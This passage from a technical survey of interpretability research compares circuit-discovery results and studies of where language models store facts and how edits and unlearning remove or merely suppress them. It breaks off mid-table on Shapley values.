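This explanation is easy to test by comparing how the circuit and the full model rank Brian, Justin and a third name that isn't in the prompt. If the circuit works by suppression, it should usually rank the third name above the other two, whereas the full model should rank Justin first. If the circuit also ranks Justin first, the explanation is probably wrong.

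If the explanation is right, the three-connection circuit is a degenerate solution. The larger circuits could still work differently. They are more accurate than the three connections alone, but they lose most of their above-chance accuracy without those connections.

### What the counting argument proves

The formal argument for the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis treats a circuit's effect as the sum of the effects of its connections, as in the example with 5, 4, 2 and 1. It then has four steps:

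1. Divide the possible outputs into small ranges.
2. Count the circuits and the possible combinations of ranges. If there are more circuits than combinations, two circuits must produce nearly the same output.
3. If there are enough circuits with nearly the same output, at least two of them must have little overlap.
4. If their outputs are also close enough to the full model's, both circuits give the same answers as the full model.

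The counting in steps 2 and 3 shows only that some circuits agree with one another, and they could all be wrong in the same way. To reach step 4, the proof must also assume that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's after the researcher removes the other connections. This is most of what it means for a circuit to be faithful, so the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain.

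The argument also assumes that the connections' effects roughly add up. This is reasonable for small changes, but the IOI circuits leave out about 96% of the model's connections.

The counting argument guarantees less when the success test is stricter. Suppose a researcher records only the difference between the two names' logits and sorts it into one of ten ranges. With 1,000 prompts, there are $10^{1000}$ possible results. Since 32,500 connections allow about $10^{9783}$ circuits, many circuits must give the same result. If the circuits instead have to match all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 logits, each sorted the same way, there are $10^{50000}$ possible results for a single prompt, and counting no longer guarantees that any two circuits agree. This fits the finding that circuits overlap more when they have to match the full output.

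Many circuits may add up to the same score without being separate mechanisms. In the example, 5 + 1 and 4 + 2 both act through their sum. A downstream bottleneck would allow the same two circuits.

### 75 circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits with limited overlap but interpreted them very differently. In their main task, the model has to continue a repeated sequence, such as writing "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, defined by how common each word is in the training data, and added a control group with words from all four. They used ACDC to find three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

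Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The difference was only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points but was statistically reliable in every model. Someone who compared only the connections might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

To test this, the researchers started with a core of connections that appear in all five conditions, then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved. In Pythia-410M, these added connections improved accuracy by 45.0 percentage points on words from their own condition and by 43.4 points on words from the others. The ratio of the second number to the first, 96%, is the transfer efficiency. It is near 100% when the connections help equally in all conditions and near zero when they help only in their own. Adding the same number of random connections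 improved accuracy by only 2.4 points.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency | Circuit accuracy that the core alone recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% | 14% |

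Even within a band, only 21% to 27% of the connections in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three circuits. But across all five models, a circuit's accuracy on new words from the same band was within 2% of its original accuracy on average. Most of the variation in connections therefore makes little difference to performance.

The core, which contains only the connections found in all five conditions, recovers less of the accuracy as the models get larger. When the researchers kept every connection found in at least three conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits in every model above 70M parameters. A strict intersection can therefore miss a shared mechanism if each search leaves out a few useful connections.

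In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency on that task was still 94% to 99%.

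### Copying activations between rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran an interchange test, a form of activation patching. They copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another from a different frequency band, then checked whether the output followed the source prompt. In the models above 70M parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time at the best layer. The success rates for copying between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

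This is good evidence that the models represent the answer in the same format for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that they find it in the same way. The best layer was late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then, the residual stream may already contain the answer, so copying the stream would transfer the answer however the model had found it.

### Keeping a component or only its selected connections

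A circuit's score also depends on what the researcher leaves intact. Suppose an attention head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes two of them. In edge-level evaluation, the researcher keeps those two and ablates the other 98. In source-level evaluation, the researcher keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit, so the score also reflects the 98 connections excluded during the search.

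Evaluating at the source level instead of the edge level raised the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' five-condition core by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12%. Two incomplete circuits could therefore look like different successful solutions when the researcher is testing nearly the same network twice, because each keeps most of the same components and all of their connections.

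This does not explain the results from GPT-2, because Chen and colleagues kept only the selected connections. But it would matter if someone tested their circuits at the source level, since each circuit contains about 70% of the model's components.

### Whether the transfer test can detect two mechanisms

High transfer means little if the test always gives the same result. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to answer in two ways. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or use a mapping it memorised during training.

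Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating the later MLPs did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual analysis on these six.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone. The accuracy of same-rule circuits was almost unchanged on new examples. Transfer efficiency between rules was −6%, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when different prompts use different ones.

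The models in this test are much smaller than the Pythia models, and the two rules use clearly separate components. The test could still miss mechanisms that differ less. For example, ACDC keeps or removes each connection for all positions in the prompt at once, so it cannot show whether the model uses the same connection at different positions for rare and common words.

### Where the two papers disagree

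Both papers find many circuits that perform well on a task, and both reject the idea that a search finds *the* circuit. They disagree about how many mechanisms these circuits represent. Chen and colleagues count circuits with different connections as competing mechanisms that coexist in the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard them as different samples of connections from one shared computation, because the connections work equally well across conditions.

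The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Bayat Makou and colleagues don't directly contradict each other, because low overlap under one set of conditions is compatible with a shared computation under another. Chen and colleagues kept the task the same, penalised overlap and mostly required only the right answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words, didn't penalise overlap and required the circuit to match the full output distribution.

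The transfer test also cannot settle the main disagreement. In the toy model, the two redundant copies, $a$ and $b$, each respond to every request for code, so a circuit with only $a$ and a circuit with only $b$ would both transfer perfectly to new requests. The positive control is different because each prompt requires only one of the two rules. High transfer is evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but not against two mechanisms that both work for all words.

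Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish three reasons why circuits can differ:

- The search is unstable and selects different connections each time.
- Several small sets of connections can reproduce the same function.
- The model has several independent pathways.

Their results directly support the first two, but the third remains possible. The evidence is therefore too weak to establish either the "one mechanism" in the paper's title or Chen and colleagues' claim that the circuits are competing mechanisms. The IOI experiments are some evidence against independent pathways, because removing one circuit breaks the task and all 20 circuits depend on the same three connections.

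### High overlap can mislead too

The amount of overlap between two circuits does not show whether their mechanisms are the same, even when the overlap is high. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition, the IOI task and science questions, in five models. They scored components by their estimated effect on the answer, selected the top 10% for each example, and built each task's circuit from the components selected in at least half of the examples.

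They call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it damages that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons. The table gives their results for one of two scoring methods.

| Circuit made of | Median share of each example's circuit covered by the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
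|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components look stable, but ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. A model probably needs these for almost any task. Circuits for two tasks can therefore overlap heavily without implementing the same algorithm.

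Ablating a task's neuron circuit usually damages that task much more than ablating another task's circuit does, but few neurons recur across examples. The low overlap could mean that the model solves each example differently, or that many neurons make similar contributions and small differences decide which ones reach the top 10%. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the scoring method changed the circuits more than changing the task did. When Li and Subramani compared whole-component circuits for the same task from their two methods, the average overlap was 23%. Circuits for two different tasks from one of the methods overlapped by 56%. It is therefore hard to interpret an overlap between circuits without also measuring, with the same search method and level of detail, the overlap between repeated searches on the same task and the overlap between circuits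 for unrelated tasks.

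## Judging different weight edits that remove the same knowledge

Searching for circuits leaves a model's weights unchanged, but researchers can also change the weights so that the model permanently stops stating a fact. Model editing replaces the fact with another answer, such as "Sweden" instead of "Spain" for the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid, while unlearning only has to remove it. Many different changes to the weights can do either. Two changes that share no weights don't necessarily show that the model stores the fact in two places.

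### How an edit can work away from the stored fact

Suppose one of a model's 28 layers adds 6 to the logit of "Spain" when a prompt asks about the university. No other layer contributes, and the next-best answer has a logit of 2. Training any one layer to subtract 5 from that logit on this prompt lowers it to 1, so the model no longer answers "Spain". A researcher could therefore find 28 successful edits with no weights in common, even though only one layer stores the fact.

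Ablations could not produce this result, because the other 27 layers have no contribution to remove. Disjoint blocking sets therefore put a lower limit on the size of every sufficient set, but disjoint edits do not, because an edit can add a new signal as well as remove an old one.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues raised this problem for editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer completed the fact correctly. Then they restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

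They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.91, for example, scores 0.81/0.9, or 90%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Tracing hardly predicted where ROME would work best. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

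These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. If eight of the nine tested layers average above 96%, most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion does not depend on ROME alone. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

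Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this hypothesis, and they found it surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. They also argue that using tracing to find where the model carries the information is a different problem from finding where an edit can best alter the output.

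But nobody knows where GPT-J stores these facts, so causal tracing might have pointed to the wrong layers. Testing the override hypothesis properly requires a model in which we know where the facts are stored.

### Facts confined to a known tenth of the value vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, built such models by controlling which weights could learn a set of facts. They worked with the MLPs, whose output is a weighted sum:

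$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The value vectors $v_i$ are rows of a weight matrix and stay the same for every prompt. The coefficients $m_i$ depend on the prompt. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a model on questions and answers about invented authors, leaving out the 10% of them that it will later have to forget.
2. Choose a random 10% of all the value vectors in the model and train only those on the missing facts.
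3. Unlearn these facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

The researchers repeated this with five random seeds, four unlearning methods (WGA, NPO, DPO and RMU) and two models. Unlearning usually removes some other knowledge too, so they compared the whole trade-off instead of one arbitrary stopping point. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each mixture, and measured the area under the curve, where larger is better.

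| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, storage region | Llama 3.1 8B, other region | OLMo 2 7B, storage region | OLMo 2 7B, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The storage region was better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. On a second measure, how well the model had forgotten by the time its general performance fell to 95% of the original, the storage region was better in five of eight. None of the 16 differences was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Five seeds may be too few to detect a small advantage, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007, which is less than the typical variation between seeds.

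The second region held none of the new facts, because the researchers had frozen it while the model learned them, yet changing it removed the facts equally well. This is the clearest evidence that a successful edit does not show where knowledge is stored. A researcher who did not know how these models were trained could have found several regions where edits worked and concluded that the knowledge was everywhere.

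Lee and colleagues acknowledge that facts confined to chosen vectors may behave differently from facts that a model learns with all its weights. They also edited only MLPs, so the experiment does not cover storage in attention layers.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of parameters and built a score that identified the storage site almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. They then compared unlearning through the model's own weights with unlearning through LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model. The storage site matched the better choice for only 17 of 36 targets.

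That figure is close to chance mainly because LoRA was better for 35 of the 36. If about half of the facts were stored each way, as the paired design suggests, agreement had to be close to half. As with the layers of GPT-J, some places were easier to edit regardless of where the fact was stored.

The best weights to change also depend on the unlearning method. Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of parameters for NPO and for SimNPO, a simplified version of it. Only about a quarter of the parameters in each set were also in the other (an intersection over union of about 14%). Two searches can therefore select mostly different weights for the same knowledge because they use different objectives.

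### Suppression and erasure

An edit erases knowledge if it removes the information from the weights, and suppresses it if the information remains but no longer reaches the output. The formula for the MLP output shows how suppression can work. Suppose learning a fact added a vector $\delta$ to $v_1$, and the prompt for this fact gives $v_1$ a coefficient of 2 and $v_2$ a coefficient of 1. The fact then adds $2\delta$ to the output. Subtracting $\delta$ from $v_1$ erases the fact, while subtracting $2\delta$ from $v_2$ gives the same output on this prompt but leaves $\delta$ in $v_1$.

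| Prompt | Coefficients of $v_1$ and $v_2$ | Before unlearning | After changing $v_2$ | After changing $v_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 2 and 1 | $2\delta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded question | 2 and 0.5 | $2\delta$ | $\delta$ | 0 |
| Unrelated question | 0 and 1 | 0 | $-2\delta$ | 0 |

The entries show what the fact and the edit together add to the MLP's output. Both edits pass a test on the original question. After the change to $v_2$, rewording the question restores half of the signal, and an unrelated question gets a signal it should not have. Training on many prompts would reduce both problems, but $\delta$ would still be in $v_1$.

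Something similar may have happened in a second experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the model that had never learned the facts, instead of training on the model's answers. Changing the other region again worked about as well as changing the storage region. Since they drew both regions at random from the whole model, most layers contain vectors from each, and one set can compensate for the other within a layer. So comparing activations on the training prompts would not reliably distinguish suppression from erasure either.

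Relearning tests check for knowledge that remains in the weights. In the version that Deeb and Roger propose, an attacker retrains the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then tests whether the model recovers others that can't be guessed from those.

Suppose a model stores 100 facts, each of which adds 5 to the score of its answer, and the model gives any answer that scores at least 3. One edit makes a single shared change that subtracts 4 from every score, leaving each at 1. Another edit removes all the stored facts, leaving each score at 0. Neither edited model answers any of the questions. Retraining the first model on 50 of the facts can succeed by undoing the shared change, which also restores the other 50. Retraining the second model has to write the 50 facts from scratch and gives the model no information about the other 50.

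If the held-out facts return after retraining, the model probably still contained them. A failure to recover them is less conclusive, because stronger retraining might have brought them back. The test also needs edits that remove the facts equally well at the start. Otherwise, facts that one edit never removed could be mistaken for facts that came back.

### Personal data written into known weights

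In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal data of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the last two layers and a few other parts of the model. A group's data could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tried to remove the data of three groups from the models while keeping the data of the other three.

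The researchers tested three unlearning methods and an oracle, which was given the location of the weights that held the unwanted data and changed only those. For each method, they measured how well the changes singled out the weights of the groups to be forgotten. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random weight from these groups has a higher score for change than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no precision. The other columns show how much of the unwanted data the 1-billion-parameter model still produced, as a percentage of tokens.

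| Method | Email address | Phone number | Driver's licence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 39.4% | 64.9% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.515 to 0.516 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.914 to 0.915 |

MemFlex and SimNPO almost completely removed the phone and licence numbers from the model's answers, although their changes barely distinguished the storage weights from the others. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the highest AUC for each method, so a poor choice of score is unlikely to explain the weak distinction. The oracle's high AUC was expected because the researchers specified which weights it should change.

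For the resurfacing test, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people's data. They then counted how many of 100 forgotten people had data that leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Unlike Deeb and Roger, they did not retrain the model on any of the forgotten data. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large share of the forgotten people, SimNPO for fewer and the oracle for the fewest. They take this as evidence that precise edits erase knowledge instead of only hiding it.

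For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers with MemFlex. Boglioni and colleagues describe the MemFlex result as an isolated exception that needs further study.

Differences in how much each method initially removed could explain much of this pattern. Before the resurfacing test, SimNPO still produced 17.7% of the tokens in email addresses, while the oracle produced only 1.6%. For phone and licence numbers, both methods had removed nearly everything, and they were equally resistant to resurfacing. The email result may therefore show that more complete forgetting lasts longer, whichever weights the method changes.

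The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location. A fairer control would apply the oracle's objective to an equally large random set of weights outside the storage set, with the two edits matched on initial forgetting.

SimNPO's success had another side effect in the larger model. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle's fell by at most 1.5. The model still reproduced the personal data it was supposed to keep, so a test limited to personal data would not have shown this damage.

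### How the two studies fit together

Precise edits had an advantage in Boglioni and colleagues' *LACUNA* but not in Lee and colleagues' study. These results need not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues compared what the models could still do after unlearning, but did not test whether the facts could return. *LACUNA* also measured which weights had changed and how much data resurfaced. Both studies found that a method can remove knowledge from the output without targeting the weights that store it. Edits to the storage region in Lee and colleagues' models might still have resisted relearning better.

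They also provide different evidence about editing in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues restricted some edits to vectors outside the storage region, so those edits must have worked without changing it. The methods in *LACUNA* could change weights inside and outside the storage set. A low AUC shows only that they did not favour weights in the set, so their success could have come partly from changing some of those weights.

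Neither experiment shows that models normally store a fact in one place, or even that these models did. The storage weights in *LACUNA* are a known set, but they are scattered at random through nearly every layer. Retrieving one email address may require combining many of them, in which case its representation is distributed. The models also needed enough weights to store this data. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the data well enough to use.

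The known storage shows that edits can succeed outside the set of weights that stores a fact. The number of successful edits is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the fact is, though the known storage doesn't establish how concentrated it is either.

### Edits that last longer in some places

Other experiments suggest that the location of an edit does matter when the test is harder than repeating the original question. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which sport models associate with particular athletes. They compared editing components chosen for their effect on the output, using causal tracing and similar methods, with editing the MLP layers that look up the fact. To find those MLP layers, they trained probes at every layer and looked for where the athlete's sport suddenly became easier to read.

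The choice greatly affected how much of the original knowledge remained. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often. When the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited at the sites from causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

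Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the steps. The lookup layers add the sport to the model's internal description of the athlete, and later components turn it into an answer. An edit to the later components can therefore block one form of answer while leaving the sport available to others. Probes supported this account, because after edits based on tracing they could still recover the original sport from some early layers almost perfectly.

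The probe evidence is partly circular, because the researchers also used probes to choose the lookup layers, but the multiple-choice and relearning tests do not have this problem. A bigger concern is that there are only three sports, so retraining could teach a model to guess among them and be right about a third of the time if the sports were equally common. The 63% may overstate how much knowledge survived, although guessing alone would not explain the gap between the two kinds of edit. Relearning was also informative on only one task. When all the athletes to be forgotten played the same sport, the held-out answers were too easy to guess, and on a dataset of more varied facts no edited model recovered much.

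Guo and colleagues present this as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but the two papers' results largely agree. Guo and colleagues also found that tracing was a poor guide to editing, and that edits guided by it often worked no better than changing the whole model. Their new finding is that another way of locating facts can predict how well an edit lasts.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for stored knowledge directly in the weights. They identified "concept vectors", parameter vectors that encode a particular concept, by checking which words each vector promotes. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder for an attacker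 to recover.

This is good evidence that suppression is common and that some knowledge has identifiable sites. But the benchmark can include only concepts for which the researchers found a recognisable vector, so it does not show how many other concepts have one.

### When only certain layers work

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, found a much stronger effect of location in models that process both images and text. They taught models facts about invented people, then tried to make the models forget some of these people without training on examples of what to retain. They used causal tracing to rank the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and applied the same unlearning objective to equally large sets of layers. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly.

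| Layers they changed | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Highest-ranked MLPs | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| Middle-ranked MLPs | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Lowest-ranked MLPs | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers near the tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Changing the random layers caused the most forgetting of the target people, but it also destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about anyone. Only changing the highest-ranked MLPs produced substantial forgetting with good retention. The attention layers also had a strong tracing effect, but changing them did little.

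Ko and colleagues' results may differ from Lee and colleagues' because the two studies edited different kinds of regions. Lee and colleagues spread both of their regions across the whole model, so both had similar mixtures of early, middle and late layers. Ko and colleagues changed whole layers, which can differ in how much damage they tolerate as well as in what they store. They also reported one result for each set of layers, from a single run. A gentler update to the random layers might have removed the knowledge selectively before the model collapsed, so comparing the sets at equal retention would be fairer.

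Knowledge removed with the complete method was also harder to relearn. Retraining on 10% to 30% of the forgotten people raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for ordinary NPO. But the complete method also trains the model to keep answering questions about visible details, such as hair colour, so the difference isn't due to location alone.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether copying weights could add the knowledge, which suppression cannot do. They copied weights from a LLaVA model that had learned about the people into the original model, which had not, and measured how much more likely the right answers became. In the example with 28 layers, only the layer that stores the fact would transfer it, although an edit to any layer could remove it. Copying the MLP weights alone achieved about 80% of the effect of copying both the MLP and attention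 weights, and copying the attention weights alone achieved 58%. These add up to more than 100%, which suggests that the two sets of weights are partly redundant, but this could also happen without redundancy if the score rises less as the answer becomes more likely.

### Different weights on the same path

Weight edits that look different may also be variations on one solution. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, unlearned the same data twice with different random seeds and looked for a curved path between the two resulting models. Each point on the path is a model whose weights are a mixture of those two models' weights and a third's. They trained the third model so that models along the whole path would perform well. With the unlearning methods NPO and SimNPO, they found curves on which every model they tested forgot the unwanted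 text and retained the rest about as well as the two original unlearned models.

Such a path makes it harder to count the two models as separate solutions, since small steps lead from one to the other without losing the result. It is weaker evidence that they work in the same way, because both started from the same original weights and training the intermediate model could find a path even between different mechanisms.

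Cheng and Amiri also found that models on one path can differ in ways that ordinary tests of forgetting miss. Along a smooth path between two models unlearned with RMU, forgetting and retention hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage ranged from about −100 to 100, where 0 is best. Two edits with nearly the same outputs can therefore leave very different amounts of information for an attacker to find.

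## Tests that tell the structures apart

Two weight edits can give the same results on ordinary tests and still leave different information in the model. Similarly, on any one test, at least two of the five structures described at the start give the same result, so telling all five apart requires a combination of tests.

The table gives the predictions for the toy model that writes code. Components A and B each come from a successful intervention. For a localized representation, A and B are two stages of one route, since otherwise only one of them would matter. The degenerate solution pushes units that stay off in ordinary use. Activating a component means giving it the value it normally has on a request for code while the model handles a request for something else. A dagger marks a prediction that another structure in the same row shares.

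| Test | Localized | Distributed | Redundant copies | Bottleneck | Degenerate solution | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one | Code stops † | Code stops † | Code continues † | Code stops † | Code continues † | If code stops, activate one; if not, ablate both |
| Ablate both | Stops † | Stops † | Stops † | Stops † | Continues | Ablate one |
| Activate one | Code appears † | No code † | Code appears † | No code † | No code † | If code appears, ablate one; if not, check ordinary runs |
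| Activate both | Appears † | Appears † | Appears † | Appears † | No code | Activate one |
| Compare later effects | Same † | Partly the same | Same † | Same † | Same or different | Activate one, then ablate one |
| Try new inputs | Works † | Works † | Works † | Works † | Works or fails | Check ordinary runs |
| Check ordinary runs | On for code only † | On for other requests too | On for code only † | On for code only † | Never on | Activate one, then ablate one |

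The distributed structure and the bottleneck give the same results on all four tests that ablate or activate components, because $a + b - 1$ reaches 1 exactly when $(a+b)/2$ does. In the distributed structure, however, $a$ is also on for poems and $b$ for recipes, so the researcher has to record both units on those requests to tell the structures apart. A network can also have both structures at once, if it reads a distributed code through a bottleneck.

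Ordinary runs can also expose components that act as a constant background signal. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) finds that components that matter for a task change their contribution when the task is absent from the input, while those that act like a bias term do not. But a component that is never on in ordinary runs could be a dormant backup instead of a degenerate route. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when the model is measured intact. Ablating the suspected backup together with the main component shows which it is.

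### Interaction terms for pairs

Let $L(M)$ be the drop in a behaviour's score when a researcher ablates the set $M$. The interaction between A and B is

$$I(A,B) = L(AB) - L(A) - L(B)$$

The interaction between two components is the drop in score from removing both, minus the drops from removing each alone. Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when intact and 0 when lost. If either component alone can produce it, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the behaviour needs both, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If each component adds its own share, the interaction is 0. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that rescaling single effects cannot reveal an interaction, because it appears only when two components change together.

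The backup heads in GPT-2 small show a large positive interaction on the IOI task. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

But the backups do not all behave alike. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how each backup's effect changed when the name movers were ablated. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a spare copy. But for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Those three seem to contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers work, so a head can function like a name mover without being a spare copy.

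A negative interaction often means that two components are on the same route. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one in all 36 pairs of a head that reduces attention to the repeated name and a head that supplies that head with information. A negative interaction can also mean that one component's effect reverses when the other is ablated. Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit favour the wrong name once the circuit is ablated, although they help when it is intact.

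Papers also define redundancy differently. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* uses the word for pairs of features whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, although the joint effect of two full spare copies would be larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect fits features that lie on one route or disturb the same later features. A researcher should check the formula before comparing the signs of interactions, because some methods start with everything ablated and measure what each component restores, which gives spare copies a negative interaction.

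Testing every pair and every larger set takes a lot of compute, so Gong and colleagues ablate a known group and measure how much the effect of each remaining component grows. They prove that the change in a component's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the group, including those that involve three or more components. On the IOI task, this growth separated the documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC was only 0.40, so damage alone does not explain the result. The method requires the researcher to have already found one of the copies.

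### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows how the score changes as a researcher gradually weakens a component's signal. The useful comparison is between A's curve with B intact and A's curve with B ablated. In the toy model, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1, the slopes are:

| Structure | Score | Slope in $a$ with B intact | Slope in $a$ with B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | The larger of $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 |
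| Bottleneck | $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distributed | $a+b-1$, or 0 if that is negative | 1 | 0 |

Later layers can hide these patterns. If a layer after the bottleneck does not respond to values below 0.5, the final score shows the same pattern as in the distributed structure. Researchers should therefore measure the score both where the two signals first meet and at the output.

The size of the intervention also matters, since a network can look additive just because the two prompts used for patching are too alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model disappears if later layers respond linearly, and found that this interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far a patch moved the component. When two prompts differed by a single word, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996.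 With less similar prompts for the IOI task, the correlation was 0.509.

Small interactions can also add up. In the experiment on riddles, Yavuz found that only 22 of 2,112 neuron pairs interacted by more than the chosen threshold, but larger subsets of neurons typically had only about 80% of the effect predicted from the single-neuron effects.

### Three components and their Shapley values

With three spare copies, even testing every pair finds nothing, because the third copy keeps the behaviour going. The researcher also needs the three-way interaction:

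$$I(A,B,C) = L(ABC) - L(AB) - L(AC) - L(BC) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C)$$

A Shapley value summarises all the combinations in one number per component. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings fairly among the members. The calculation starts with every component ablated, restores them one at a time, and records how much the score rises when component A is restored. A's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders of restoration.

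Three components can be added in six orders. If the components are spare copies, component A raises the score from 0 to 1 only when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders. If the behaviour needs all three, A raises the score only when it comes last, which also happens in two. A's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases.

| | Three spare copies | Distributed, all three needed | Three equal shares |
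|---|---|---|---|
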